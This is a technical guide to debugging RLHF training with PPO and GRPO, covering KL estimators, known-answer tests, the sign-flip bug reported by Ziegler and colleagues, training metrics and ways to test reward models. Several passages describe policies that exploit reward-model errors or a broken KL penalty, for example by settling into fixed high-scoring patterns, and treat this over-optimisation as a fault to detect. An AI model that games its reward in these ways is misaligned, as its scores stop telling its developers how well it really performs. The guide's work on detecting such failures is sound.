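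Hugging Face gives top-k sampling, which restricts the sampler to the k most likely tokens, as one cause of negative KL estimates. For example, the reference model might give two leading tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, while the policy has lowered them to 0.4 and 0.2 and moved the rest to rarer tokens. The true KL is at least 0.31 nats, but with k = 2 the sampler picks only the two leading tokens, and each adds ln(2/3), or about −0.41 nats, to the estimate. Over 100 such tokens, the estimate is about −41 nats. At a KL coefficient of 0.05, the penalty becomes a bonus of about 2 points, which the policy may gain more easily than a better score from the reward model.

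A minimum response length can have the same effect. Until the response is long enough, the sampler ignores the end-of-text token, so the policy can put 90% of its probability on that token and still keep writing. Every other token then has about a tenth of its reference probability, which contributes −2.3 nats. (The FAQ describes the policy as lowering the end-of-text probability, but that would push the estimate up.)

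Hugging Face recommends switching off the minimum length and both top-k and top-p sampling, which exclude unlikely tokens. The first-batch KL check can't detect these settings because every token, however it was sampled, contributes zero while the policy and reference model are identical. An engineer has to read the settings the sampler actually used, or watch for a negative average KL estimate after the policy has started to change. A KL estimator common in GRPO code is never negative, so it would hide the problem.

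### A task with a known answer

The previous checks each test one part. A known-answer test runs the whole loop on a task whose result the engineer can work out in advance. The engineer replaces the reward model with a few lines of code, changes nothing else and trains a small model. For instance, the reward could be 1 for a response of 40 to 50 tokens and 0 for any other length. The policy can learn to stay in this range only by learning when to produce the end-of-text token, so the test also checks the mask.

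The policy that maximises the penalised reward has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

With a reward of 0 or 1, this gives a success rate of

$$p^* = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

where $p$ is the reference model's success rate. If the reference model hits the target 10% of the time on every prompt and the KL coefficient is 0.25, the best policy hits it 86% of the time at a KL of 1.6 nats. Its penalised reward is 0.86 − 0.25 × 1.6 = 0.46.

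A run that stays at 10% isn't learning, and one that reaches 86% at a KL of 10 nats is changing the policy far more than the task requires. No policy can average a penalised reward above 0.46, so a run that stays above that value has a bug. The first thing to look for is a negative KL estimate.

Ziegler and colleagues ran a harder version of this test. They trained a model with 124 million parameters to continue passages from books in a positive tone, and the known reward came from a classifier trained to tell positive product reviews from negative ones. They compared the model's reward with the best achievable reward at the same KL. A significant gap remained after 2 million continuations, but longer training largely closed it. Falling somewhat short of the computed value therefore doesn't prove that the code is wrong.

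They also used the classifier in place of human labellers and trained a reward model on its choices. With 20,000 to 60,000 choices, PPO did nearly as well as with direct access to the classifier. This version also tests the code that trains the reward model and connects it to PPO. It is still easier than real RLHF because the classifier's choices are consistent, whereas the researchers agreed with one another on only about 60% of their own four-way comparisons.

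Passing the test rules out faults that would prevent learning on any task, such as a reversed reward, scores credited to the wrong responses, failed weight transfers or a mask that removes the end-of-text token. The test does not cover the real reward model or how the program formats text for it. Settings that work in the test may also be wrong for a larger model or longer responses, and some faults appear only on many processors or after hundreds of updates. A milder bug, such as including some padding in the loss, may slow learning without stopping it, so the exact checks are still necessary.

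A correct program can still fail the test. If the reference model hits the target once in 10,000 responses, for example, the program has almost no successful responses to learn from.

### The sign error

Ziegler and colleagues described a bug that shows why the known-answer test is worth the time. While they were training models to write positive continuations, a rewrite of their code flipped the sign of the reward. Negating the whole penalised reward turns $r - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}$ into $-r + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}$, which rewards the policy for moving away from the reference model and would usually produce gibberish. But the bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, so the policy in effect maximised $-r - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}$ and learned to write fluent text that scored as low as possible. The researchers had told labellers to give very low ratings to sexually explicit continuations, so the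 model soon wrote nothing else. They were asleep while it trained and found the problem only after the run had finished.

The first-batch checks would not have caught this, because the KL starts at zero whatever its sign, and the bug affected neither the ratios nor the masks. The KL could have looked healthy for the whole run, since the policy was staying close to the reference model. In the length test above, however, the success rate would have fallen from 10% towards 0.2% instead of rising towards 86%. The replacement reward has to enter the code exactly where the reward model's score does, because the test will miss the bug if the reward enters after the faulty line.

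Hugging Face suggests a quicker check, which is to give the reward model plainly good and plainly bad responses and see whether their scores differ. Engineers can also test the code between the reward model and the advantages by confirming that the good response in such a pair gets the higher advantage. Teams should repeat the check after every change to the training code, since Ziegler and colleagues introduced their bug while rewriting a working program. A rule that stops the run when the reward model's raw scores keep falling could have ended their run overnight.

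### Details from an early reproduction

In October 2023, Huang and colleagues published a checklist of implementation details aimed at matching the learning curves of OpenAI's 2019 code. Their 2024 paper lists more than 20 details for summarisation. The dropout, padding and end-of-text rules above are probably the most important, because breaking them makes the ratios or scores wrong. The paper gives reasons for most of its details but reports an ablation for only one PPO detail, reward whitening.

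Reward whitening divides the rewards in each minibatch by their standard deviation. The policy trained with whitening wrote shorter summaries, and GPT-3.5 preferred them less often. Among summaries of similar length, the policies did about equally well with and without whitening, so whitening seems to have affected length more than quality. A team that saw only the lower win rate could easily have blamed the reward model.

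If a prompt was longer than 512 tokens, Huang and colleagues removed its last paragraph instead of cutting it off mid-sentence, which shortened one post from 519 tokens to 449. They also ended each prompt with "TL;DR:" and no trailing space, and began each response with a space. A stray space can change how the text splits into tokens, and the reward model then scores a format it wasn't trained on.

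Later guidance agrees with much of this. Lambert, for example, gives the same conventions for placing the score and initializing the value model. The clearest disagreement is over padding, where Hugging Face recommends the shared token that Huang and colleagues warn against. Length limits should be set for each project. Huang and colleagues' summaries had at most 53 tokens, and Hugging Face's example settings limit responses to 32 new tokens, which would cut off most chat responses.

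### What to save

The training program normally discards each batch after using it, so a team has to decide before the run what data to keep. For each response, it should save the token IDs, the mask, the reward model's raw score, the value model's predictions and the advantages. It should also save each token's log-probability under the sampler, the trainer and the reference model. The sampler's and trainer's values need separate columns so the team can check whether they agree.

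Storing six 4-byte numbers per token takes about 12 MB for a batch of 512 responses with 1,000 tokens each. A run of 2,000 batches would need about 25 GB, less than two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model's weights.

Verma also recommends keeping a manifest for every run. It should list the random seeds, the loss-averaging method, the versions of the model, training library, sampling program and CUDA, and hashes of the tokeniser, chat template and evaluation script. It should also state which KL estimator the run uses and whether the KL penalty is in the reward or the loss. Verma traces most of the failures in his catalogue to one of these entries.

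Checkpoints should contain the policy, the value model, the optimiser's state, the random-number state and the position in the prompt list, so that a restarted run continues where the old one stopped. Verma warns that checkpoints can fill the disk and crash a run at around update 80, and recommends keeping only the latest two. But by the time anyone notices a problem, both may have been saved after it began. Also keeping one checkpoint from every few hundred updates gives the team a healthy policy to go back to. The saved first batch is useful even if the run succeeds, because an engineer can replay it after a library upgrade to check whether the probabilities, masks or scores have changed.

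## Reading the training metrics

Engineers usually look first at the average reward and the training loss, but both curves can look healthy while the policy gets worse. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) recorded such a case when they trained a 7-billion-parameter Chinese chat model with plain PPO. The prompts came from a set of 28,000, mostly requests for help, with some that invited harmful answers. The reward rose and the loss converged smoothly, but human judges and GPT-4 did not find the answers with higher rewards better, and the policy's win rate against its starting model fell.

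The researchers compared good and bad runs to find metrics that changed when training went wrong. As reward scores diverged from human judgements, the policy moved away from the reference model, its answers grew longer and its perplexity fell. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the policy gives to the tokens it samples, so a value near 1 means that the policy gives nearly all of its probability to those tokens. The policy had settled into fixed patterns that earned unusually high scores.

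They then tried the common refinements of PPO to prevent the collapse. Dividing rewards by a running standard deviation made no visible difference, and neither PPO's clip range nor gradient clipping mattered much. Normalising and clipping the rewards kept runs stable for a while, but the metrics kept drifting, and the researchers expected those runs to collapse later. Only a KL penalty and an entropy bonus gave lasting stability. The KL penalty had a coefficient of 0.05 in the main test. The entropy bonus rewards the policy for keeping its token probabilities spread out, but changing one of its thresholds by 10% made a run fail, so they recommended the KL penalty.

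The final recipe combined the penalty with normalised and clipped rewards, and training stayed stable for 10,000 steps. On English prompts that invited harm, human judges preferred the trained model's answers in 62% of comparisons and the starting model's in 5%. On requests for help, the figures were 44% and 30%.

Later results support the warning about reward curves but weaken the case for the KL penalty as a cure. Two of Huang and colleagues' runs ended in over-optimisation despite the same coefficient of 0.05. *The post-training instrument cluster* (von Csefalvay, 2025), a practitioner's guide to monitoring, cites a theoretical argument from *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that a KL penalty may not prevent over-optimisation if the reward model occasionally makes extremely large errors. A large KL isn't always bad, since the best variant in Chen and colleagues' comparison had the highest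 KL. Zheng and colleagues worked mainly with 7-billion-parameter models and list the effect of model size as an open question.

### Scores and response lengths

The score distribution is the spread of raw reward-model scores over a batch, before normalisation and the KL penalty. In a healthy run, most of the distribution moves up and then levels off. Batches with different distributions can have the same average. For example, the average is 1.5 if every response scores 1.5, but also if 90% score 1.0 and 10% score 6.0. When Zheng and colleagues scored responses to a sample of validation prompts at several points in training, the distribution kept its shape while training was stable and developed a long tail after the run collapsed.

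A long tail of high rewards can come from reward-model errors or from real improvement. For example, a policy that has learned to write working code might score much higher on the few coding prompts in the batch. The quickest way to tell which is to read about twenty responses from the tail.

TRL logs the raw score, the KL penalty and their sum for PPO, and it helps to plot all three separately. If the score rises by 1 point and the penalty also grows by 1 point, the sum stays flat. An engineer who watches only the sum will think the policy has stopped changing when it is moving quickly.

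For response length, von Csefalvay recommends comparing the average for all responses with the average for those that ended by themselves. If 80% of responses finish after an average of 200 tokens and the program cuts off the other 20% at 1,000, the two averages are 360 and 200. A widening gap means that more responses are hitting the limit, which matters because those responses usually get the fixed score of −1.

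Two common causes of growing response length are a reward model that favours long answers and a loss that gives them too much weight. Verma describes the second in runs with verifiable rewards, where median length kept climbing after accuracy had stopped improving, typically between steps 100 and 200. He attributes this to averaging the loss over all tokens in the batch. To tell the causes apart in RLHF, an engineer can sample several responses to each prompt and check whether the longer ones score higher. If they don't, the loss averaging and the end-of-text mask are more likely causes than the reward model.

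Answer length can also change in a good run. Zheng and colleagues saw similar early shifts in length and perplexity with every method they tried, including the stable ones. They suspected that these shifts reflected a preference of the reward model. An early change in length is therefore a poor reason to stop training, but it does justify comparing answers of similar length.

### KL from the reference model

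In a healthy run, the KL from the reference model starts at zero, rises while the policy learns, then rises more slowly as the penalty offsets further gains in score. A steady rise together with falling output quality suggests over-optimisation, but the KL curve alone can't show whether the reward model or the KL coefficient is the cause. A policy can also collapse without an unusually high KL.

The value on the plot depends on the estimator. John Schulman, the lead author of PPO, described three in his 2020 note *Approximating KL Divergence*. For a token sampled from the policy, let $\ell = \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}} - \log \pi_\theta$ be the log ratio of the reference model's probability to the policy's. The estimators are

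$$k_1 = -\ell, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\ell^2, \qquad k_3 = e^{\ell} - 1 - \ell$$

For example, one sampled token might have become more likely under the policy ($\ell = -1$) and another less likely ($\ell = +1$).

| Estimator | Token with log ratio −1 | Token with log ratio +1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| $k_2$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $k_3$ | 0.37 | 0.72 | 0.54 |

These log ratios would arise if the policy gave two possible tokens probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27 while the reference model gave them 0.27 and 0.73. The true KL would be 0.46 nats. With enough samples, both $k_1$ and $k_3$ average to that value, because the policy picks the first token 73% of the time. But $k_1$ is much noisier, and in this example it takes about 33 times as many tokens as $k_3$ to get an equally precise average. $k_2$ gives 0.5 for either token here and is accurate only when the two models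 are close.

The signed estimator $k_1$ can look calm because positive and negative terms cancel. In a small batch this happens by chance. It can also happen systematically if an older policy wrote the rollouts. Let $\mu$ be the policy that sampled them. The average of $k_1$ then tends towards

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\mu \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\mu \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

If the sampling policy is 0.03 nats per token from the reference model and the updated policy has since moved 0.03 nats from the sampling policy, the KL estimate is zero. The estimate falls as the policy moves further from the sampling policy. PPO code usually computes the KL penalty before updating on a batch, so this problem mainly affects stale rollouts and GRPO code that puts the KL term in the loss.

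$k_3$ has a different weakness, which is that a single unlikely token can sharply raise its average. If a token is e⁸, or about 3,000, times less likely under the policy than under the reference model, and the sampler still picks it, that token contributes about 2,970 nats. In a batch of 10,000 tokens, it raises the $k_3$ average by 0.3 but lowers the $k_1$ average by only 0.0008. Logging both estimators makes these cases easy to recognise. If $k_3$ spikes and $k_1$ barely moves, a few tokens are responsible, whereas a lasting gap between them suggests cancellation or rollouts from the wrong distribution.

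### Entropy

Entropy measures how spread out the policy's probabilities are at each token, averaged over the batch. Two equally likely tokens have an entropy of 0.69 nats, and a 99% to 1% split has 0.06. Entropy normally falls during training as the policy becomes more confident, then levels off. Verma describes a typical collapse as a fall from about 0.4 to below 0.05, with nearly identical responses to each prompt that all get the same reward. Verma's figures come from runs with verifiable rewards. Entropy is measured the same way in RLHF, but its normal level depends on the model and the prompts.

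Average entropy can be low even when the policy hasn't lost its variety. A 100-token response with 10 real choices at 1 nat each and 90 predictable tokens at 0.02 nats each has an average entropy of 0.118 nats. If the policy adds 100 more predictable tokens, such as a polite closing, the average drops to 0.069. The policy is just as uncertain at every real choice, but the average is now below the 0.10 floor that Verma suggests for an alarm.

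In Zheng and colleagues' experiments, perplexity shifted early in both stable and unstable runs, so treating a shift alone as a sign of instability would also have produced false alarms. A policy's perplexity on its own responses is roughly the exponential of its entropy, so an entropy of 0.4 corresponds to a perplexity of about 1.5.

Sampling eight responses to each of a few dozen fixed prompts is a direct way to test whether entropy has fallen too far. If the responses still differ in content and independent evaluation scores are steady, the run can continue. If the responses have become nearly identical, entropy is too low for that task. The cause might be the learning rate, the clip range or a reward that strongly favours one kind of answer, and the entropy curve alone isn't enough to tell which. Rising entropy needs the same check, because the policy may be exploring or its text may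 be becoming incoherent.

### The size of each update

KL from the sampling policy measures how far the updates have moved the policy since it generated the current rollouts. If sampling and training alternate, this KL starts near zero on each batch and grows a little with each pass over the batch. It starts higher if the rollouts are stale. A jump means an update was unusually large, although the reward can still look normal.

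Small updates can add up to a large KL from the reference model. Suppose each of 100 batches moves the policy by 0.00001 nats per token. The policy ends up about 0.001 nats from its starting point if the updates point in unrelated directions, but about 0.1 nats away if they all point the same way, because KL grows roughly with the square of the change. A rising reference KL with a flat sampling KL therefore suggests steady pressure from the reward or a weak KL penalty rather than a few oversized updates.

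The clip fraction starts at zero on a fresh batch and usually rises on later minibatches. If it climbs steeply, the learning rate or the number of passes is a likely cause. If it is already high on the first minibatch, the cause is usually stale rollouts or a problem that the first-batch checks will find. Some libraries count every token outside the range, and others count only those whose gradient the clip removes, so engineers shouldn't compare clip fractions between libraries without checking the code.

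The largest importance ratio can reveal a problem that the average ratio hides. If the sampler draws from the old policy's full distribution, the expected ratio is always 1:

$$\sum_a \pi_{\mathrm{old}}(a)\,\frac{\pi_\theta(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(a)} = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a) = 1$$

If the probabilities of two tokens change from 0.5 each to 0.9 and 0.1, the ratios of new to old probability are 1.8 and 0.2, which still average 1. One token with a ratio of 1,000 in a batch of 500,000 tokens raises the average by only 0.002.

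The maximum ratio tends to grow with the number of tokens, so the 99.9th percentile is worth logging as well. The maximum can also be large when the policy has hardly changed, because a rare token whose probability rises from 0.000001 to 0.0001 has a ratio of 100. Such a token matters most when its advantage is negative, because PPO then puts no upper limit on its weight. It therefore helps to log the largest ratio separately for tokens with negative advantages.

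The model's architecture can also produce extreme ratios. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. Verma reports that about 10% of the experts chosen for a token can change in one update, which can push the clip fraction towards 1 and make the gradients overflow. Lowering the learning rate may help, but the underlying problem differs from an ordinary oversized step.

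The gradient norm is the length of the gradient before clipping. In a healthy run it fluctuates around a fairly stable level. A spike may come from an outlying score, which gives one response a huge advantage, or from an extreme importance ratio. The largest advantage and the largest ratio in that batch will usually show which. If the code combines the policy and the value model in one norm, the value loss may have caused the spike instead, so separate norms are more useful. A norm near zero means the batch provides almost no training signal. The rewards could be identical, the mask could be removing every token, or the policy could have nothing more to gain.

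### The value model's explained variance

Explained variance compares the value model's errors with the variation in the rewards it is trying to predict:

$$\mathrm{EV} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(G_t - V(s_t))}{\mathrm{Var}(G_t)}$$

Here $G_t$ is the penalised reward that the response earned from token $t$ onward. If $G_t$ has a variance of 4 and the value model's errors have a variance of 1, the explained variance is 0.75. A score of 0 means the value model does no better than a constant guess, and a negative score means it does worse. In a healthy run the curve rises early and stays positive. A sharp fall suggests that the policy has started writing responses whose rewards the value model can't yet predict, or that the rewards have become noisier.

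Some code replaces $G_t$ with the value model's training target. With $\lambda = 0$, that target is the reward at one token plus the value model's prediction at the next token. Most tokens earn almost no reward, so a useless value model can appear accurate because its predictions at neighbouring tokens are similar. Computing the target from the rewards the response actually earned avoids this.

Explained variance can be misleading even when it is calculated correctly. It ignores constant errors, so a value model that is always 3 points too high can have an explained variance of 1. A value model can also score well just by recognising easy prompts. If differences between prompts account for three quarters of the variance in reward, a model that predicts each prompt's average reaches 0.75 without knowing which response to that prompt is better. Calculating explained variance within groups of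 responses to the same prompt removes the effect of differences between prompts, but neither version can detect reward-model errors.

### Groups with equal rewards

For GRPO, the equal-reward share is the proportion of groups in which all responses earn the same reward, which leaves the policy nothing to learn from. If the reward is binary and each response succeeds with probability $p$, the expected share for groups of $G$ responses is $p^G + (1-p)^G$. With eight responses, it is under 1% at a success rate of 50% and about 66% at either 5% or 95%. The average reward can't replace this metric, because a policy that always solves half of the prompts and never solves the other half has an average reward of 0.5 even though the rewards within every group are equal.

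Verma almost stopped a healthy run because equal rewards made it look as if it had failed. He was training a 32-billion-parameter model on hard competition mathematics, with eight attempts per problem. On about 70% of steps, every attempt in the batch failed, so the reward was 0, the loss was exactly 0 and all the importance ratios were 1. He had already drafted the order to stop the run when he noticed that, on the other steps, the average reward was 0.48 and the policy was learning.

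When a policy solves 95% of its attempts, at least 66% of its eight-response groups will have equal rewards on average, even if it has learned the task well. Verma treats a high share of equal-reward groups as a sign that the reward no longer provides a training signal, and varied groups under a high average reward as a sign that the policy has learned all it can, but this distinction doesn't hold near the top of the scale. The program should count groups where every response succeeds separately from groups where every response fails. Many all-success groups mean the prompts are too easy for further training, while many all-failure groups mean the prompts are too hard or the reward code is broken.

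In RLHF, reward-model scores rarely tie exactly, so the share of groups whose responses all receive the same reward should be close to zero. A rise usually has a mechanical cause. The policy may be producing identical responses, the reward server may be returning a default value, or every response in a group may have reached the length limit and received −1.

A share of zero doesn't guarantee a useful signal, however. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* describes agents that earned 10 points for completing a household task and a tiny bonus for predicting what they would see next. When all four attempts at a task failed, their rewards differed only in the bonus and a small penalty for invalid actions. GRPO's division by the standard deviation blew these differences up. Bonus weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 all produced advantages of about 7 to 9 in size, and all three runs ended with a success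 rate of at most 1%. (Values that large were possible because the program normalised up to 200 individual steps together.)

In those runs, the share of groups with equal rewards could have looked fine when computed on the total reward, even though it would have been high for the task reward alone. Adding a small length or format bonus to a reward model's score could cause the same problem in RLHF whenever the scores in a group are nearly tied, so teams that do this should log the spread within groups separately for each part of the reward.

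### Which published limits have evidence

The most reliable checks follow from definitions, such as checking that importance ratios equal 1 on the first minibatch of fresh data. Most published alarm thresholds have much weaker support.

Verma suggests intervening when the KL exceeds 0.5 or when entropy stays below 0.10 for about ten steps. He also suggests clipping gradients at a norm of 1.0. He calls these values "starting points, not universals", and they come from one author's runs with verifiable rewards. Zheng and colleagues saw almost no difference between runs with different gradient-clipping thresholds, so their results give little reason to prefer 1.0 to another common value.

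A fixed KL limit is meaningful only if it is specified as per token or per response. The best possible policy in the previous section's length test has a KL of 1.6 nats per response, so a limit of 0.5 nats per response would stop a perfect run. With a limit of 0.5 nats per token, a 200-token response could reach 100 nats, which is more than either of Huang and colleagues' failed runs reached. Von Csefalvay's example code uses 0.5 as the default limit for both the KL from the reference model and the KL from the sampling policy. A KL of 0.5 nats per token from the sampling policy is very large for a single batch, since typical token probabilities would change by a factor of about 2.7.

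von Csefalvay gives several other limits without data to support them. He would investigate a clip fraction above 30% or below 1%, but zero is the correct value for a run that takes one step per fresh batch. He also recommends reducing the size of updates when TRL's logged ratio regularly leaves the range from 0.5 to 2. That value is a batch average, which should stay near 1 even after some large updates, so the alarm would miss many of them. His limit of a 30% change in average length is a reasonable prompt to read some responses. As a rule for stopping a run it would be risky, given the early shifts in stable runs.

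An early-warning rule in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* has better evidence because the study counted its false alarms. The rule, which builds on the variance of rewards within groups, flagged all three held-out collapses 13 to 73 steps in advance. It flagged at most one of 11 healthy runs, and that run later turned out to perform below the baseline. With so few healthy runs, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 40%. The rule was also designed for one kind of bonus in agent training, so an RLHF team could reuse the testing method but not the rule itself.

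The timing of warnings is also uncertain. Verma says that other metrics usually change 30 to 100 steps before the reward breaks down, and that reward curves lag the policy's real ability by 50 to 100 steps. In one of his examples, a 30-billion-parameter model looked stuck at 1.2% accuracy, then reached 5.0% by step 10 and 29.7% by step 20. The example is a good reason not to stop a run after a few flat steps, but a delay of under 20 steps is weak evidence for a lag of 50 to 100.

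Teams can set better limits from their own past runs. For each metric, they can record the range across several successful runs with the same model family, prompts and library. They can then count how often a proposed alarm would have gone off in those runs, since an alarm that would have stopped half of them is useless even if it catches every bad run.

### Patterns across several metrics

Verma uses the reward, the equal-reward share and a held-out evaluation together to decide whether a flat run is learning. The table below extends that approach to the other metrics. Each cause it lists is only the most likely one, and the last column gives a check that could rule it out.

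| Pattern | Most likely cause | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| Score and independent evaluation rise, and KL levels off | Healthy training | Nothing beyond the regular evaluations |
| Score and reference KL rise steadily while evaluation falls, with normal ratios | Reward-model error or a KL coefficient that is too low | Whether people and the reward model already disagree at a small KL |
| Score and length rise while evaluation stays flat | A reward model that favours long answers, or a length-biased loss | Whether longer answers to the same prompt score higher |
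| The largest ratio and gradient norm jump, then KL rises and the score falls | Unstable update | Stored probabilities and advantages in the first abnormal batch |
| Ratios differ from 1 on the first minibatch of every batch | Stale rollouts, training-inference mismatch or a bug | The sampler's and trainer's probabilities for the same tokens and weights |
| $k_1$ stays near zero or turns negative while $k_3$ rises | Cancellation, or rollouts from a different distribution | Sampling settings and staleness |
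| Entropy falls, responses become near copies and evaluation falls | Loss of variety | When the change began, and whether the reward model favours the repeated pattern |
| Entropy falls while responses still differ and evaluation holds steady | Growing confidence or more predictable text | Entropy at the tokens where responses diverge |
| Explained variance falls while the score and ratios look normal | A value model that lags behind the policy, or noisier rewards | Prediction errors on recent responses, and repeated scores for the same response |
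| Score is flat, KL stays at zero and the gradient norm is near zero | No training signal, often from constant rewards or a faulty mask | Raw scores, advantages and masks for one batch |
| Score is flat, KL stays at zero and the gradient norm is normal | A learning rate near zero, a failed weight transfer or a very high KL coefficient | Whether the trainer's and the sampler's weights change after an update |
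| Reward is flat and most groups are equal, but evaluation improves | Learning from the few groups with mixed results | Rewards and gradients on the mixed groups alone |

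## Testing the reward model

Teams usually judge a reward model by its held-out accuracy, the share of unseen comparisons in which it gives the higher score to the answer people preferred. Low accuracy is a good reason to suspect the reward model. The smallest reward model in Huang and colleagues' runs matched the judge's choice only about 40% of the time, and the policy trained with it ended up over-optimised. High accuracy is much weaker evidence that the reward model is sound, because older policies or other models usually wrote the held-out answers, and the figure may not apply to what the current policy writes. Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the two scores are.

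### What held-out accuracy leaves out

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured both problems in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* Human labels would have cost too much, so they used scores from an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the "true" quality of each response. They then trained five reward models on comparisons labelled by ArmoRM. The training sets differed in how many prompts had responses from the initial RLHF policy. The other prompts had responses from UltraFeedback, a public comparison dataset.

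| Prompts with the starting policy's responses | Accuracy on that policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.630 |
| 75% | 65.6% | 73.2% | 0.616 |
| 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.555 |
| 25% | 61.6% | 75.4% | 0.438 |
| 0% | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.314 |

A team choosing a reward model by its accuracy on UltraFeedback would have picked the one in the last row, which was the worst at ranking the responses it would score in training. Razin and colleagues found that policies learned poorly from such reward models, which also tended to cause over-optimisation.

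The last column is the variance of the scores a reward model gives to the policy's different responses to the same prompt, with all reward models on a common scale. If one reward model scores four responses −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and another scores them −0.15, −0.05, 0.05 and 0.15, they rank the responses identically and have the same accuracy. But the variances are 1.25 and 0.0125, so the second reward model provides little signal for updating the policy.

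Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3, so the minimum time doubles if the variance falls to an eighth. Low variance makes the gradient small and keeps it from growing quickly as the policy changes. The proof assumes exact gradients and a very small learning rate, so they also ran experiments. They squeezed ArmoRM's scores together without changing their order, which produced a reward model with perfect accuracy and a variance of 0.111. A 2.8-billion-parameter policy trained with it improved much more slowly than policies trained with less accurate reward models.

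After one pass over the prompts, the gain in true quality correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These figures come from a few reward models, including the one built to be accurate and slow, so they don't show that accuracy does harm. In longer runs, true quality levelled off sooner with less accurate reward models and could even fall. The experiments used RLOO, a simpler relative of PPO without a value model, but in both methods the policy learns from differences in score.

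Even an accurate reward model can cause a flat run if its scores barely differ between responses to the same prompt. To test for this, an engineer can sample eight responses to each of 200 prompts, calculate the variance of the scores within each prompt, average those variances and divide the result by the variance of all the scores. A share of 5% would mean that nearly all of the variance comes from differences between prompts, which the policy can't choose.

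### Benchmark scores and PPO results

RewardBench, the best-known public test of reward models, also measures accuracy on fixed pairs of responses. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models at the time, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse RLHF results.

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained four reward models and used each in PPO on the same 13-billion-parameter chat model. Before PPO, the chat model averaged 56.8 on their evaluation suite. The third column gives the gain from sampling 16 responses and keeping the one the reward model scores highest, measured on a subset of the same evaluations.

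| Reward model | RewardBench score | Gain from best of 16 | Average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 5.8 | 62.2 |
| 13B, mixed data | 79.8 | 7.3 | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 10.3 | 62.8 |
| 70B, mixed data | 73.9 | 9.5 | 61.8 |

An 18.8-point difference between reward models on RewardBench made no visible difference to the policy's average score after PPO. The reward model with the best RewardBench score produced the lowest average, but all four averages lie within 1.2 points, and another random seed might reverse the order. Scores on some individual skills did change with the reward model. On grade-school maths problems, the policy scored 58.0% with the larger UltraFeedback reward model and 53.0% with the smaller one.

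*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder benchmark built mostly from new human prompts. In most of its categories, the reward model has to pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing earns 25%. Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the results of best-of-16 selection. The researchers then ran PPO with 17 of these models. Very low benchmark scores roughly predicted poor PPO results, but reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good ones.

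The large failures came from mismatches between the reward model and the PPO run. Some of the highest-scoring reward models barely helped the policy because they were trained from a different starting model. Results also dropped when the reward model's training prompts differed from the PPO prompts. Lowering the KL coefficient from 0.05 to 0.0325 didn't close the gap for reward models with a different starting model. Malik and colleagues therefore advise teams to apply a top reward model's training recipe to their own base model instead of downloading its weights.

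The comparison used only the best intermediate checkpoint for each reward model over several settings, so a reward model that ruined the policy late in training could look as good as one that didn't. Similar peak results therefore don't imply that two reward models are equally safe in a long run.

### Relabelling responses from the run

The most direct test compares the reward model with fresh human judgements of responses that the policy wrote during the run.

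1. Choose the reference model and several checkpoints at increasing KL, for example 3, 10 and 25 nats. Include one from before quality fell.
2. Take 400 prompts from the training set and sample two responses to each prompt from every checkpoint, with the run's own sampling settings.
3. For the same prompts, also pair a response from the reference model with one from the latest checkpoint.
4. Show the pairs in random order to people who know neither the scores nor which checkpoint wrote what. Give a fifth of the pairs to a second person.
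5. Score exactly the same text through the PPO program's own formatting code.
6. Calculate how often the reward model agrees with people at each checkpoint, then split the results by length and topic.

Step 3 matters because an error shared by all late responses cancels out when both responses in a pair come from the same checkpoint. For example, if every late response opens with a compliment, both get the same undeserved bonus, and the reward model may still rank them correctly. The bonus can be detected only by comparing a late response with an earlier one.

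The second labels in step 4 help estimate how often a reward model could agree with a labeller. Suppose each pair has a better answer and each person independently picks it with probability $p$. Two people then agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. If they agree on 75% of pairs, $p$ is about 0.85, so even a perfect reward model would match a single labeller only about 85% of the time.

| Result | Most likely meaning |
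|---|---|
| Agreement is already poor on the reference model's responses | Reward-model error that a higher KL coefficient can't fix |
| Agreement is good up to 10 nats and then falls, while people still agree with one another | The policy has left the range in which the reward model works |
| The reward model and the second labellers both agree less with the first labellers | The responses have become too similar to rank |
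| Agreement is poor only on one topic or on long answers | Too few training comparisons of that kind |
| Agreement stays high within and across checkpoints, but quality fell | The fault probably lies in the PPO settings, the updates or the code |

With 400 pairs and agreement near 70%, the standard error is 2.3 points for one checkpoint and 3.2 for the difference between two. A 10-point fall is clear, but a 5-point fall could be chance. A topic with 50 pairs has a standard error of 6.5 points, so results on topics this small are better for suggesting follow-up tests than for drawing conclusions.

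One test for length bias compares how often people prefer the longer response with how often the reward model scores it higher. If people prefer it in 55% of pairs and the reward model scores it higher in 75%, the reward model overvalues length, even if its overall agreement with people seems acceptable. Score gaps can also be checked against human preferences. Under the training formula, people should prefer the higher-scoring response 88% of the time when it leads by 2 points. If they prefer it only 60% of the time, the largest gaps are the least reliable, even though they influence the policy most.

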